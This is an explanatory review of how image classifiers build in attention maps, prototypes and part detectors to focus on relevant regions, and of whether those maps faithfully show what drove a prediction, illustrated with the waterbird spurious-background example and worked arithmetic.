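# Building attention into image classifiers so that they focus on relevant regions and show where they looked

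## What it means for a classifier to attend to part of an image

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from thousands of labeled examples. The label alone doesn't show which part of the picture led to it. Some classifiers therefore compute a map of the most important regions as a step toward choosing the label, and researchers say that such a classifier "attends" to those regions. They hope this makes the answers more accurate, because irrelevant parts of the picture count for less, and lets people check them.

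A bird classifier shows why it is useful to check which parts of an image a network relies on. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network, ResNet-50, then labelled 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This gap is good evidence that the network relies on the background at least some of the time. Water is a spurious cue here because it goes with the waterbird label in the training data but does not make a bird a waterbird. When the network correctly labels a particular picture of a duck on a lake, accuracy figures cannot show whether it relied on the duck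 or the lake, but a map of the relevant regions might.

### From pixels to a label

Suppose the picture measures 224 by 224 pixels, as in the waterbird pictures in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, a stack of layers that slide small filters over a grid of numbers. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the values in a small window, often 3 by 3. Some layers move the window two steps at a time, which halves the grid's height and width. The last convolutional layer outputs a 7 by 7 grid with a vector of 2,048 numbers at each location, called the feature map. Each of the 2,048 numbers belongs to a channel, which tends to have high values where a particular pattern occurs, such as a curved bill or rippled water.

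The network then averages the 49 vectors into one. For each class, a final linear layer multiplies the 2,048 averages by a separate set of learned weights and adds the results to get a score. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) describes a waterbird classifier that ends this way, with a final layer that turns 2,048 numbers into two scores. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

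It is tempting to treat the top-left vector of the 7 by 7 grid as a description of the top-left corner of the picture, but it can hold much more than that. The part of the image that can influence a given value inside the network is that value's receptive field, and the field widens with every layer. One 3 by 3 filter draws on 3 by 3 pixels. A second on top of it draws on 5 by 5, and a third on 7 by 7, which is the example in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021). Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for the width of the field in a network of *L* layers:

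$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer *l*, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer *i*, which is how many steps its window moves at a time. A stride multiplies the contribution of every later layer. For example, if the first of the three filters has a stride of 2, the field grows from 7 pixels to 11. The page for the same researchers' software library, *receptive field*, lists a field 483 pixels wide for ResNet-50, more than twice the width of the picture. By their formulas, the field of the top-left location runs from 239 pixels outside the picture to pixel 243 inside it, so even a corner of the feature map can carry information from every pixel.

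The pixels in a deep value's theoretical receptive field do not all influence it equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measured how much a deep value changes when a single pixel changes slightly. The influence was strongest at the centre of the field and fell off roughly as a bell curve, because central pixels reach the output by many more paths than outer ones. In a network for 32 by 32 pixel images, with a theoretical field of 74 by 74, training enlarged the effective field a good deal, but it still did not fill the image. A deep location therefore probably reflects its own neighbourhood most. The architecture does not guarantee this, however, and if the background helps to predict the label, training can lead the vector at a bird's head to include information about the surrounding water.

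Vision transformers skip the gradual widening. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, directly to a sequence of image patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the bird picture becomes 196 patches, and each patch becomes a vector. In every layer the network derives three further vectors from each patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one patch with the keys of all patches, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the patch's vector with the weighted sum of the values. In matrix form, with *D* the length of the query and key vectors, this step (self-attention) is

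$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}\right)V$$

Any patch in a transformer can draw on any other from the first layer on, so the theoretical receptive field is the whole image. How far patches actually attend depends on the weights, so *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) measures the size of the receptive field by the average distance over which patches attend to one another. The class scores usually come from one extra vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and gathers information from all of them.

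### Class activation mapping

The averaging step near the end of a network like ResNet-50 makes it possible to trace a class score back to locations. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, named the technique class activation mapping. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of channel *k* at location $(x,y)$, $w_k^c$ for the weight of channel *k* in the score of class *c*, and *N* for the number of locations. Global average pooling (the averaging of each channel over all locations), followed by a linear layer, gives the score

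$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

Because both operations are sums, weighting the averages gives the same result as averaging the weighted values. The score is thus an average over locations, and $M_c(x,y)$ is each location's contribution to it. Zhou and colleagues use a sum where *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses an average; the two differ by the constant factor *N*, and the map is the same. To display the map, one enlarges it to the size of the image and overlays it on the image.

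An invented example with a 2 by 2 grid of locations and two channels shows how this works. One channel responds to a bird's head and the other to rippled water. The waterbird score weights the head channel by 2 and the water channel by 1, while the landbird score weights them by 3 and 0.

| Location | Head channel | Water channel | Waterbird map | Landbird map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
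| Top right | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The scores are 5 for waterbird and 3 for landbird, which softmax converts to an 88% probability of waterbird. The head contributes 40% of the waterbird score, and the three water locations contribute 60%. Setting those three locations to zero changes the scores to 2 and 3, so the prediction flips to landbird. If the bird is a waterbird, the map shows that the classifier got it right because of the lake.

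The map for a single class can mislead. Here the head is the brightest location in the waterbird map, but it favours landbird by 12 to 8. A prediction depends on the difference between the scores, and subtracting the landbird map from the waterbird map gives −4, 2, 6 and 4, so all the support for "waterbird" over "landbird" lies on the water. Someone who looked only at the waterbird map would see a bright bird and wrongly conclude that the bird led the classifier to choose "waterbird".

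The arithmetic is exact for the feature map, but applying the result to the picture assumes that each location describes the pixels underneath it. If a location's receptive field covers the whole image, some of the 4 at the head may come from water. Zhou and colleagues say the method identifies exactly which regions the network uses to tell classes apart, which is a stronger claim than the formula supports.

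The technique also requires the network to end in averaging and a single linear layer. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of several older networks to meet this requirement, which in most cases lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. They also removed some convolutional layers to get a sharper map, which gave GoogLeNet a grid of 14 by 14 instead of 7 by 7. The map also helped improve classification on a set of 200 bird species. Accuracy was 63.0% with features from the full image, 67.8% with features from a crop around the region the map highlighted, and 70.5% with boxes that people had drawn. Cropping removes background and probably also enlarges the bird, so the result does not show which of the two helped.

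### Three objects with one name

Researchers use "attention map" for at least three different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

In a transformer, attending to part of an image usually refers to the internal weights between patches. These form a large table in every layer, so people often visualize only the weights that the class token gives to each patch. *Masked Autoencoders are Robust Data Augmentors* (2022) uses these class-token weights to guess where the object is, then keeps the patches with the highest weights and erases the rest. The weights are used in the prediction, but they apply to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed.

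The phrase can also mean the output of a module built to weight regions. *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) adds a side branch that outputs a map with one number between 0 and 1 for each location. The main network uses these numbers to rescale its feature map before it classifies the image. Training adjusts the branch together with the rest of the network. The phrase fits this case best, because the branch's map is a grid of weights that sets how much each location counts in the next step of the prediction.

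Finally, a separate method can compute a heat map for a trained network. Grad-CAM does this using gradients, and LIME does it by perturbing the input. Fukui and colleagues call Grad-CAM's output an attention map too. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) list "saliency map", "interpretation map" and "heatmap" as other names in use, and choose "attribution map" to avoid confusion.

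### Telling the truth and looking right

The distinction between built-in and post-hoc explanations matters more than the confusion over names. A built-in explanation is computed by the model and used in making its prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method that is applied after training and plays no part in the model's predictions. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the two as rival schools and calls the built-in kind "intrinsic". Class activation mapping is a borderline case, because the map's values add up to the score but no later step of the network uses the map.

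An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's decision depended on, and plausible if it looks right to people. It can be either one without the other. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell a case in which researchers deliberately trained a classifier on wolves in snow and huskies without snow, and the heat map for a misclassified husky highlighted the snow. The heat map correctly showed what the classifier relied on, even though snow is an absurd reason to call an animal a wolf. Madsen and colleagues worry more about the opposite case, in which "false but convincing" explanations give people unwarranted confidence in the model.

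An explanation built into a model is not necessarily faithful. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention in older text models, where the weights show clearly how the model weighs its intermediate vectors. But those vectors come from a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and may have moved information from one word to another's position, so a high weight at a word need not mean that the word mattered. Large receptive fields create the same difficulty for images. This complicates a finding in *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026), which reports that standard vision transformers often classified an image correctly while the map showed little attention on the object, in one example a cat. The networks may have relied on the background, or information about the object may already have spread to other patches, in which case the map was misleading. The maps alone cannot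 show which explanation is correct.

One response is to use the map as a mask that limits what reaches the classifier. A hard mask has weights of only 0 or 1, so it either keeps or removes each region. A soft mask allows any weight between 0 and 1, so regions that get little attention still contribute. If a soft mask gives the lake a weight of 0.1, a tenth of its signal still reaches the classifier, and training can compensate by making that signal ten times stronger. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, count this as one of two leaks. The other is late masking, which applies the mask to deep features, after information from the whole image has mixed, rather than to the input as early masking does.

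### What is in dispute

Researchers study whether the map accurately shows what determined the classifier's answer. They also study whether making a network focus improves its accuracy, especially on pictures whose background contradicts the pattern in the training data, and whether people who receive the maps understand or use the classifier better.

Researchers have taken four main positions on how to get there:

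- Attention inside the network can do both jobs, raising accuracy and explaining the prediction with the same map, as Fukui and colleagues claim for theirs.
- A classifier should decide by recognising parts, so that its reasons take the form of a resemblance between a patch of the picture and something it has learned.
- A classifier must be unable to receive the rest of the image, because, as Aniraj and colleagues argue, only then can the removed regions have no influence on the answer.
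- It is better to train the network without such constraints and compute explanations afterwards, with methods that work on models nobody designed to be explained.

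## The view that attention inside the network both improves and explains it

When a network multiplies its features by an attention map, the map affects the prediction and can help the network learn. If the map misses the useful part of the picture, the network classifies worse, and training then pushes the map toward that part. A post-hoc heat map can highlight the wrong region without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

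The network also produces the attention map in the same forward pass as the label, whereas Grad-CAM needs a backward pass to obtain gradients. Because the map is part of the network, designers can add terms to the training loss that make it smaller or pull it toward regions that experts have marked.

An attention map can be hard to interpret even when the network uses it to classify the image. Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, accept that attention weights are an unreliable guide to the decision in many deep networks, because later layers keep combining what the weights selected. They propose letting the weights affect the class score only through simple sums. The designs below differ mainly in how much computation lies between the map and the score.

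### The Attention Branch Network

Fukui and colleagues built their 2018 network by cutting an existing one, such as ResNet, in two. The layers before the cut form the feature extractor, which turns the picture into a feature map *g*. The layers after the cut form the perception branch, which gives the final answer. A third component, the attention branch, takes *g* and produces the attention map *M* in five steps:

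1. It passes *g* through convolutional layers of its own, with a stride of 1 so that the grid keeps its resolution.
2. A further convolution turns the result into *K* grids, one for each of the *K* classes.
3. The branch averages each grid to get a class score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Up to this point it is a small classifier of its own, modelled on class activation mapping.
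4. Another convolution merges the *K* grids into one, by taking a weighted sum of the *K* values at each location.
5. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, squeezes every value into the range between 0 and 1. The result is *M*.

The perception branch then classifies the picture from *g* and *M* together. Training minimizes the plain sum of two losses, one for the attention branch's predictions and one for the final predictions:

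$$L = L_{att} + L_{per}$$

Fukui and colleagues see the first loss as their advance over earlier attention modules, which learned their weights without direct supervision. This loss trains the *K* grids to respond where there is evidence for each class. It doesn't act on *M* itself, because the branch's own predictions don't depend on the merging in step 4. Only the final loss can train the network to combine the grids.

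There are two ways to apply the map to each channel *c* of the feature map:

$$g'_c = M \cdot g_c \qquad \text{or} \qquad g'_c = (1+M)\cdot g_c$$

The second is the default, and the difference matters to anyone who looks at *M*. Suppose a channel has the value 4 at both the bird and the lake, and the map gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the lake a weight of 0.1.

| | Bird | Lake | Lake's share |
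|---|---|---|---|
| Feature *g* | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| *M·g* | 3.6 | 0.4 | 10% |
| *(1+M)·g* | 7.6 | 4.4 | 37% |

The default form slightly strengthens the lake's signal. Since *M* lies between 0 and 1, the factor 1+*M* lies between 1 and 2, so attention can at most double the signal at an attended location relative to an ignored one, and it never removes anything. A user who looks at *M* sees the bird weighted nine times as heavily as the lake, but the ratio applied in the perception branch is only about 1.7 to one.

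Fukui and colleagues chose this form to keep the low regions of the map from dropping to zero, and because it was slightly more accurate. The evidence that it is more accurate is weak. They compared it with the plain product at five network depths on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. It had the lower error at four depths, by less than half a percentage point each time, but the plain product was better by 0.76 points at the fifth, ResNet-44.

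The map can also affect what the network learns. During training, the correction from the final loss is multiplied at each location by the same factor as the features, *M* or 1+*M*, so the features at attended locations change more. Fukui and colleagues report lower error than the unmodified networks on several datasets. They also plotted the features of 5,000 car photographs in two dimensions. The photographs clustered by the car's pose before the network applied the map, and by both pose and finer shape afterwards. This fits the idea that focusing helps. But the attention branch's own loss also trains the feature extractor, so part of any gain over a plain ResNet may come from that second loss rather than the map.

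Merging the *K* grids also has a drawback for the user, because *M* no longer shows which class a region supports. In one picture of a seat belt and an Australian terrier, the map highlighted both. Fukui and colleagues count this as a success, but the user cannot tell from the map which object led to the label. They met a similar problem when they trained a network to recognize 40 attributes of a face at once, such as a beard or an earring. They reasoned that a single map cannot focus on several targets, so they gave each attribute its own map. In that version they used the plain product.

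### A query for each class

*A Simple Interpretable Transformer for Fine-Grained Image Classification and Analysis* (Paul, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) introduces INTR, a model that produces a separate attention map for each class instead of condensing the picture into one vector for all classes. INTR learns one query vector per class and compares it with the keys of all locations in the feature map. This is called cross-attention because the queries come from the classes, while the keys and values come from the picture.

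For class *c*, softmax turns the comparisons into weights $\alpha_n^{(c)}$ that add up to 1 over the locations *n*. The model uses them to average the value vectors $v_n$, and then multiplies the average by a learned vector *w*. The class score is therefore

$$S_c = w^\top \sum_n \alpha_n^{(c)} v_n = \sum_n s_n\,\alpha_n^{(c)}, \qquad s_n = w^\top v_n$$

All classes share the same *w*, so the factor $s_n$, which Paul and colleagues call the salience of a location, depends on the picture and not on the class. Only the attention weights can make one class score higher than another. An invented example with three locations shows the arithmetic.

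| Location | Salience | Waterbird attention | Landbird attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wing | 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Water | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Class score | | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The waterbird query wins because more of its attention falls on locations with high salience. The user sees the attention weights laid over the picture but not the salience, which can be misleading. The landbird map is brightest at the water, yet the bill and the wing contribute 2.4 of the 2.9 points. Salience can also be negative, in which case a bright location counts against the class. Paul and colleagues defend showing only the attention by arguing that a class can win only if its attention lines up with the salience. This is a fair rule of thumb for the winning class, but it doesn't justify their also using the maps of losing classes to understand why the model did not choose them.

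The shared *w* is the most important choice in the design. If two classes attended to a picture in the same way, they would get the same score, so training has to make their maps differ. Paul and colleagues point out that this is no longer necessary if each class has its own vector $w_c$, because the model could then classify correctly even if every query spread its attention evenly over the whole picture. They trained such a variant, and for a hummingbird called the Green Violetear its maps were less distinct from one another and less consistent across pictures.

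Even when attention maps have to differ, the difference may be very small, because nothing limits the size of the salience. If two locations have salience 100 and −100, a class with attention of 0.52 and 0.48 scores 4, while a class with 0.48 and 0.52 scores −4. Softmax turns that gap into near certainty, though the two maps would look the same.

The sum above is exact for a single layer of attention. The full model has six layers, and each layer's output becomes the queries for the next, so a class's final vector can carry information that earlier layers gathered from other parts of the picture. Each layer runs eight attention computations (heads) in parallel, and the user sees only the eight maps from the last layer. For the Painted Bunting, for example, one head consistently attended to the tail and another to the breast across different pictures.

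In every layer the class queries also exchange information with one another, so the map for a class depends on which other classes are candidates. Paul and colleagues tested this with butterflies. With all 65 species as candidates, the query for *Heliconius melpomene* attended to a broad set of features. When the researchers blanked out every query except those of this species and its look-alike *Heliconius elevatus*, the attention moved to small wing markings, including ones that biologists use to tell the two apart. The map seems to show what distinguishes a species from the other candidates, which is closer to how the prediction works than a picture of the butterfly's most noticeable parts would be.

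### Evidence for and against a class

In *SCOUTER*, Li, Wang and colleagues use a similar sum but remove the problem of the hidden sign. Each class has a vector called a slot, which plays the part of INTR's query. The slot starts from random values, gathers features from the picture and updates itself, three times over. The attention weights come from a sigmoid instead of a softmax, so they need not add up to 1, and a class can attend to nearly nothing or to the whole picture. The class score is

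$$S_c = e \sum_n a_n^{(c)} f_n, \qquad e = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

Here $a_n^{(c)}$ is the attention of class *c* to location *n*, and $f_n$ is the sum of the 64 feature channels at that location. This sum is the same for all classes, and it cannot be negative because the network sets negative feature values to zero. There is no other layer between the sum and the softmax that produces the probabilities, so the formula holds for the full model.

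With *e* = +1, attention can only raise a class's score, so the network classifies best when it attends to something in the picture for the correct class and to nothing for the wrong classes. With *e* = −1, attention can only lower a score. If $f_n$ is 4 at some location, for example, attending to it with a weight of 0.9 lowers the class's score by 3.6. The network then classifies best when it attends to nothing for the correct class and, for each wrong class, to something in the picture that rules that class out. In a picture of a hen, a positive network shows the user why the bird is a hen, while a negative network shows why it is not a cock.

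The sizes of the maps are consistent with this. Li and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and measured the total attention for each class, apparently as a fraction of the picture. In the positive network, the average was 0.048 for the correct class and 0.004 for very different classes. The order reversed in the negative network, where the average was 0.010 for the correct class and 0.020 for very different classes.

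The designer chooses *e* before training, so a trained network can give reasons either for a class or against it. Someone who wants both needs two networks, and each explains only its own decisions. This matters for medical diagnosis, the use Li and colleagues have in mind, where they argue that doctors also need reasons to rule a disease out.

SCOUTER also lets the designer control the size of the map. The training loss adds up all the attention weights and multiplies the total by a constant λ, so that a larger λ makes attention more expensive:

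$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \sum_{c,n} a_n^{(c)}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 shrank the average positive map for the correct class from 0.156 to 0.048, with no clear effect on accuracy. It also changed which region the network relied on. With a small λ, the network used the neck feathers to tell that the hen was not a cock, and with a larger λ it used the wattle. Several regions of a picture may each be enough to determine the label, and λ influences which of them the network learns to use. A small map is therefore partly a result of the designer's choice of λ. It may still be faithful, since the network with the larger λ may really depend on the wattle, but it is not evidence that other classifiers do. Li and colleagues also report that training becomes unstable with more than 100 classes.

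### Attending to named concepts

A bright patch on a wing shows where a classifier looked, but it leaves open whether the color, the pattern or the shape mattered. Rigotti and colleagues address this by having the network attend to concepts that people have named, such as black wings. Each concept has a learned vector. The patches of the picture supply the queries and the concepts supply the keys, so each patch divides its attention among the concepts. Averaging over all patches gives one number per concept, $\gamma_c$, and the score of class *i* is

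$$S_i = \sum_c \gamma_c\,\beta_{ci}$$

The weight $\beta_{ci}$ sets how strongly concept *c* counts for or against class *i*, and after training it is the same for every picture. Suppose the averages are 0.5 for webbed feet, 0.3 for a long bill and 0.2 for brown wings. If the waterbird class has weights of 6, 2 and −1 for these concepts, its score is 3 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 3.4. If the landbird class has weights of −2, 1 and 4, its score is −1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 0.1.

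Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting the average $\gamma_c$ to zero must lower the probability of concept $c$'s preferred class, which is the class for which the concept is worth the most points. This is because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the preferred class loses more points than any other. In the example, setting webbed feet to zero takes 3 points from waterbird and gives 1 to landbird, which changes the scores to 0.4 and 1.1 and flips the prediction. The probability of any other class may rise or fall.

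The user sees which concepts received the most attention and, for concepts that describe a part of the bird, where in the picture they received it. A concept such as the bird's overall shape has no location, so for birds Rigotti and colleagues use a second module that works from the class token, and they average the two modules' scores.

The guarantee concerns the number $\gamma_c$, and the formula does nothing to tie that number to the concept's name. The tie comes from an additional term in the training loss:

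$$L = L_{class} + \lambda \lVert A - H \rVert^2$$

*A* is the table of attention weights between patches and concepts, and *H* is the target table based on human annotations. Rigotti and colleagues varied λ on a set of everyday objects with 64 annotated attributes. As λ rose from 0 to 5, the mismatch with the annotations fell from 0.246 to 0.060, while accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.5%. The proof applies equally to the network with λ = 0, even though its concept names were arbitrary. Rigotti and colleagues describe the explanations as "faithful by design" and "plausible by construction". The first phrase is justified for the averages, but the second is too strong, because training only encourages the match with human concepts and cannot ensure it on a new picture.

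When the match does hold, named concepts make errors easy to diagnose. In one test, the task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and the concepts were the ten digits. One network classified an 8 as odd. Its attention was mostly on the concept 9, an understandable mistake given the sloppy handwriting.

### Sharpening self-attention itself

INTR, SCOUTER and the Concept Transformer all put a new component on top of a network that extracts features. *Inhibited Self-Attention* instead changes the attention step inside every layer of a vision transformer. Softmax always gives every patch a positive weight, however badly its key matches the query, so a little of the background always gets through. The method computes a second set of weights with the signs of the raw scores reversed (softmin), which gives the worst match the largest weight. It subtracts the second set from the first:

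$$\tilde{A}_j = \max\left(\text{softmax}_j - \alpha\,\text{softmin}_j,\; 10^{-10}\right)$$

It then rescales the results to add up to 1 again. The strength of the inhibition, α, starts at 1, and the network adjusts it during training. With α = 1 and raw scores of 2, 1 and −1, the weights change as follows.

| Patch | Raw score | Softmax | Softmin | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 2 | 70.5% | 4.2% | 82.0% |
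| Wing | 1 | 25.9% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Lake | −1 | 3.5% | 84.4% | 0.0% |

Since $e^{-x} = 1/e^{x}$, the softmin weights are the reciprocals of the softmax weights, rescaled to add up to 1. They therefore contain nothing new, although the paper presents the method as recovering information from negative scores that softmax throws away. The subtraction keeps the patches in the same order, cuts off those below a threshold that depends on the other weights, and redistributes their weight among the rest. This may still be useful, because a standard transformer has no equally direct way to reduce a weight to almost zero.

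The paper reports that the resulting maps focus more sharply on the object. Its measure, Attention-on-Objects, is the share of a map's total weight that falls inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. On about 12,500 pictures, the modified transformer scored higher than the standard one at every setting. When the measure counted only the strongest parts of each map, the gap exceeded 25 percentage points.

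The researchers drew these maps with CheferCam, a separate method for estimating relevance in a trained transformer, which they consider more accurate than raw attention. The sharper picture is therefore a post-hoc explanation of a network with modified attention, not a display of the attention weights themselves. The maps are also scored on how well they match people's judgment of where the object is, which tests plausibility and not faithfulness. The rise in accuracy on waterbirds on land, from 81.6% to 83.8%, is better evidence that the network relies less on the background, though the gain is small.

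The architecture also lets the background affect the answer in other ways. In the version that produced the accuracy figures, the network averages the final vectors of all patches and classifies from the average, so a lake patch contributes directly even if no other patch attends to it.

### What the architecture fixes and what training decides

To compare the designs, it helps to separate what must be true of any network with a given design from what depends on how its training went.

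| Design | What the architecture fixes | What training decides |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Branch Network (default form) | Every location passes on at least its original features, and at most twice as much | Whether the later layers make use of the difference |
| INTR (single layer) | Classes with identical maps get identical scores | How much the maps differ, and how salient each location is |
| SCOUTER | Attention can only raise a class's score, or only lower it | Which of several sufficient regions a class attends to |
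| Concept Transformer | Without a concept's weight, its preferred class becomes less probable | Whether the weight follows the concept it is named after |
| Inhibited Self-Attention | Patches below a threshold get almost no weight in that step | Whether the background falls below the threshold |

Nothing in the middle column makes a network attend to the bird rather than the lake. Because water is a spurious cue in the waterbird pictures, a network can lower its loss by attending to the lake. The hope that one map will both explain and improve a network depends on the useful region also being the relevant one, which the training data do not ensure for these pictures. Of the losses described here, only the one that compares attention with human annotations trains a network to attend to what people consider relevant, and someone must supply those annotations.

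The exact sums in INTR, SCOUTER and the Concept Transformer are also over locations in the feature map, each of which can already hold information from much of the picture. Any of the three could therefore give all its attention to the location of the bird's head and still base its answer on water elsewhere in the picture.

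## The view that a classifier should decide by recognising parts

The Concept Transformer can show what it found in a picture and where, but people have to annotate the concepts first. Part-based classifiers are designed to produce recognizable evidence from image labels alone. They learn parts that recur across pictures, such as a beak or a striped wing, and score each class by the parts they detect.

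Maps that each follow the same part across images are easier to check than a single heat map. If one map covers the bird's head in picture after picture, a user can name it "head" and will notice when it lands on the feet. Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) argue in *PDiscoNet* that such a mistake is a reason to distrust the answer, even if the network highlighted the right object. A single heat map would not reveal the mistake, because all of it would still lie on the bird.

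Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, also want the network to show what a part resembles. They liken this to how radiologists diagnose a tumor by comparing it with typical examples. Their network shows a patch of the new picture next to a patch of a training picture, and the similarity between the two counts toward the score.

### How ProtoPNet scores a class

The network, ProtoPNet, starts from the 7 by 7 feature map of an ordinary convolutional network. It also learns a set of vectors called prototypes, ten for each of the 200 species in CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs. Each prototype is as long as the vector at one location of the feature map, so the network can compare the two directly. It computes a class score in four steps:

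1. For each prototype $p_j$, it computes the squared distance to the vector $z$ at each of the 49 locations.
2. It turns each distance into a similarity, which is high when the distance is small:

$$\text{sim}(z, p_j) = \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

3. It keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, so each prototype ends up with one number and one best location.
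4. A linear layer turns these 2,000 numbers into the class score.

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. A few very close matches can therefore outweigh many loose ones.

At first, each class has a weight of 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other classes. One test picture of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.499 to a head prototype of that species and 4.392 to a wing prototype. Suppose it also had a similarity of 2 (an invented number) to a head prototype of another species.

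| Prototype | Similarity | Points for red-bellied woodpecker | Points for the other species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied head | 6.499 | 6.499 | −3.250 |
| Red-bellied wing | 4.392 | 4.392 | −2.196 |
| Other species' head | 2.000 | −1.000 | 2.000 |
| Score | | 9.891 | −3.446 |

The full score adds the contributions of the other 1,997 prototypes in the same way. In the last stage of training, Chen and colleagues push the negative weights toward zero so that the network relies less on reasoning that a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another. If those weights were zero, the woodpecker's score would be 10.891.

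One extra loss term pulls at least one location in each training picture toward a prototype of the correct class, and another pushes every location away from the prototypes of the wrong classes. Training then replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a training picture of the same class, a step called projection. Each prototype is now the vector the network computes at one location in one training picture, so the user can look at that picture. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change correct predictions that are confident enough, provided the prototypes move only a little.

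To show the user a patch, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the picture and draws a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. It does the same for the photograph the prototype came from. The box does not affect the score. Much of the criticism of ProtoPNet concerns this step.

Depending on the underlying network, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below the same network without prototypes to 2.9 points above it. These tests used pictures cropped to the bird with hand-drawn boxes, so they don't show whether prototypes help a network ignore a background such as a lake. Some prototypes still matched background patches. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to such prototypes usually come from several classes, and they automatically remove prototypes that show this pattern. That rule would probably miss a spurious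 cue such as water in the two-class waterbird pictures, because most water patches there come from a single class.

### A few parts that all classes share

ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes are too many for a person to inspect comfortably. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024) object in *PDiscoFormer* that the prototypes are often redundant, and that even later models that share prototypes between classes use more than 500. PDiscoNet, which PDiscoFormer builds on, instead learns a small number *K* of parts shared by all classes, between 4 and 16 in the bird experiments.

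PDiscoNet learns one prototype for each part and one more for the background. At each location $(i,j)$ of the feature map, it compares the vector $z_{ij}$ with all *K* + 1 prototypes and divides a total weight of 1 among them:

$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{e^{-\lVert z_{ij}-p^k\rVert^2}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1} e^{-\lVert z_{ij}-p^l\rVert^2}}$$

For example, a location with squared distances of 0.5 to the head prototype, 2.5 to the wing and 3 to the background belongs 82% to the head, 11% to the wing and 7% to the background. The network uses these weights to combine the feature map into one vector for each part. A linear layer turns each part's vector into class scores, and the network averages these over the *K* parts, excluding the background, to get the final scores. The user can see the head's score for each species, but not which training example the head resembled.

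The network learns to locate parts such as the head without annotations of where they are. It learns them from class labels and from several loss terms that penalise unhelpful ways of dividing up the image.

| Loss term | Used in | What it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Both | Wrong labels |
| Orthogonality | Both | Parts whose vectors point in similar directions, and so may duplicate each other |
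| Equivariance | Both | Part maps that don't move with the object when the picture is shifted, rotated or scaled |
| Presence | Both | A part that appears in none of the pictures in a training batch |
| Concentration | PDiscoNet | Parts that spread out over the picture |
| Total variation | PDiscoFormer | Changes in weight between neighboring locations, and so ragged or scattered parts |
| Entropy | PDiscoFormer | Locations that divide their weight among several parts |
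| Background presence | PDiscoFormer | Pictures with no background near the edges |

Both models also drop whole parts at random during training. Otherwise the network might learn to identify every bird from its head without making the other parts informative.

The concentration loss suits birds, which have one head and one tail, each fairly compact, but works much less well for a snake or a plant with leaves all over the picture. PDiscoFormer replaces it with total variation, which allows a part to be any size and to consist of several pieces. Aniraj and colleagues found that they had to compensate for this freedom, so they added the entropy loss and a form of random noise that pushes each location toward a single part. They also started from DINOv2, a vision transformer already trained on unlabeled pictures.

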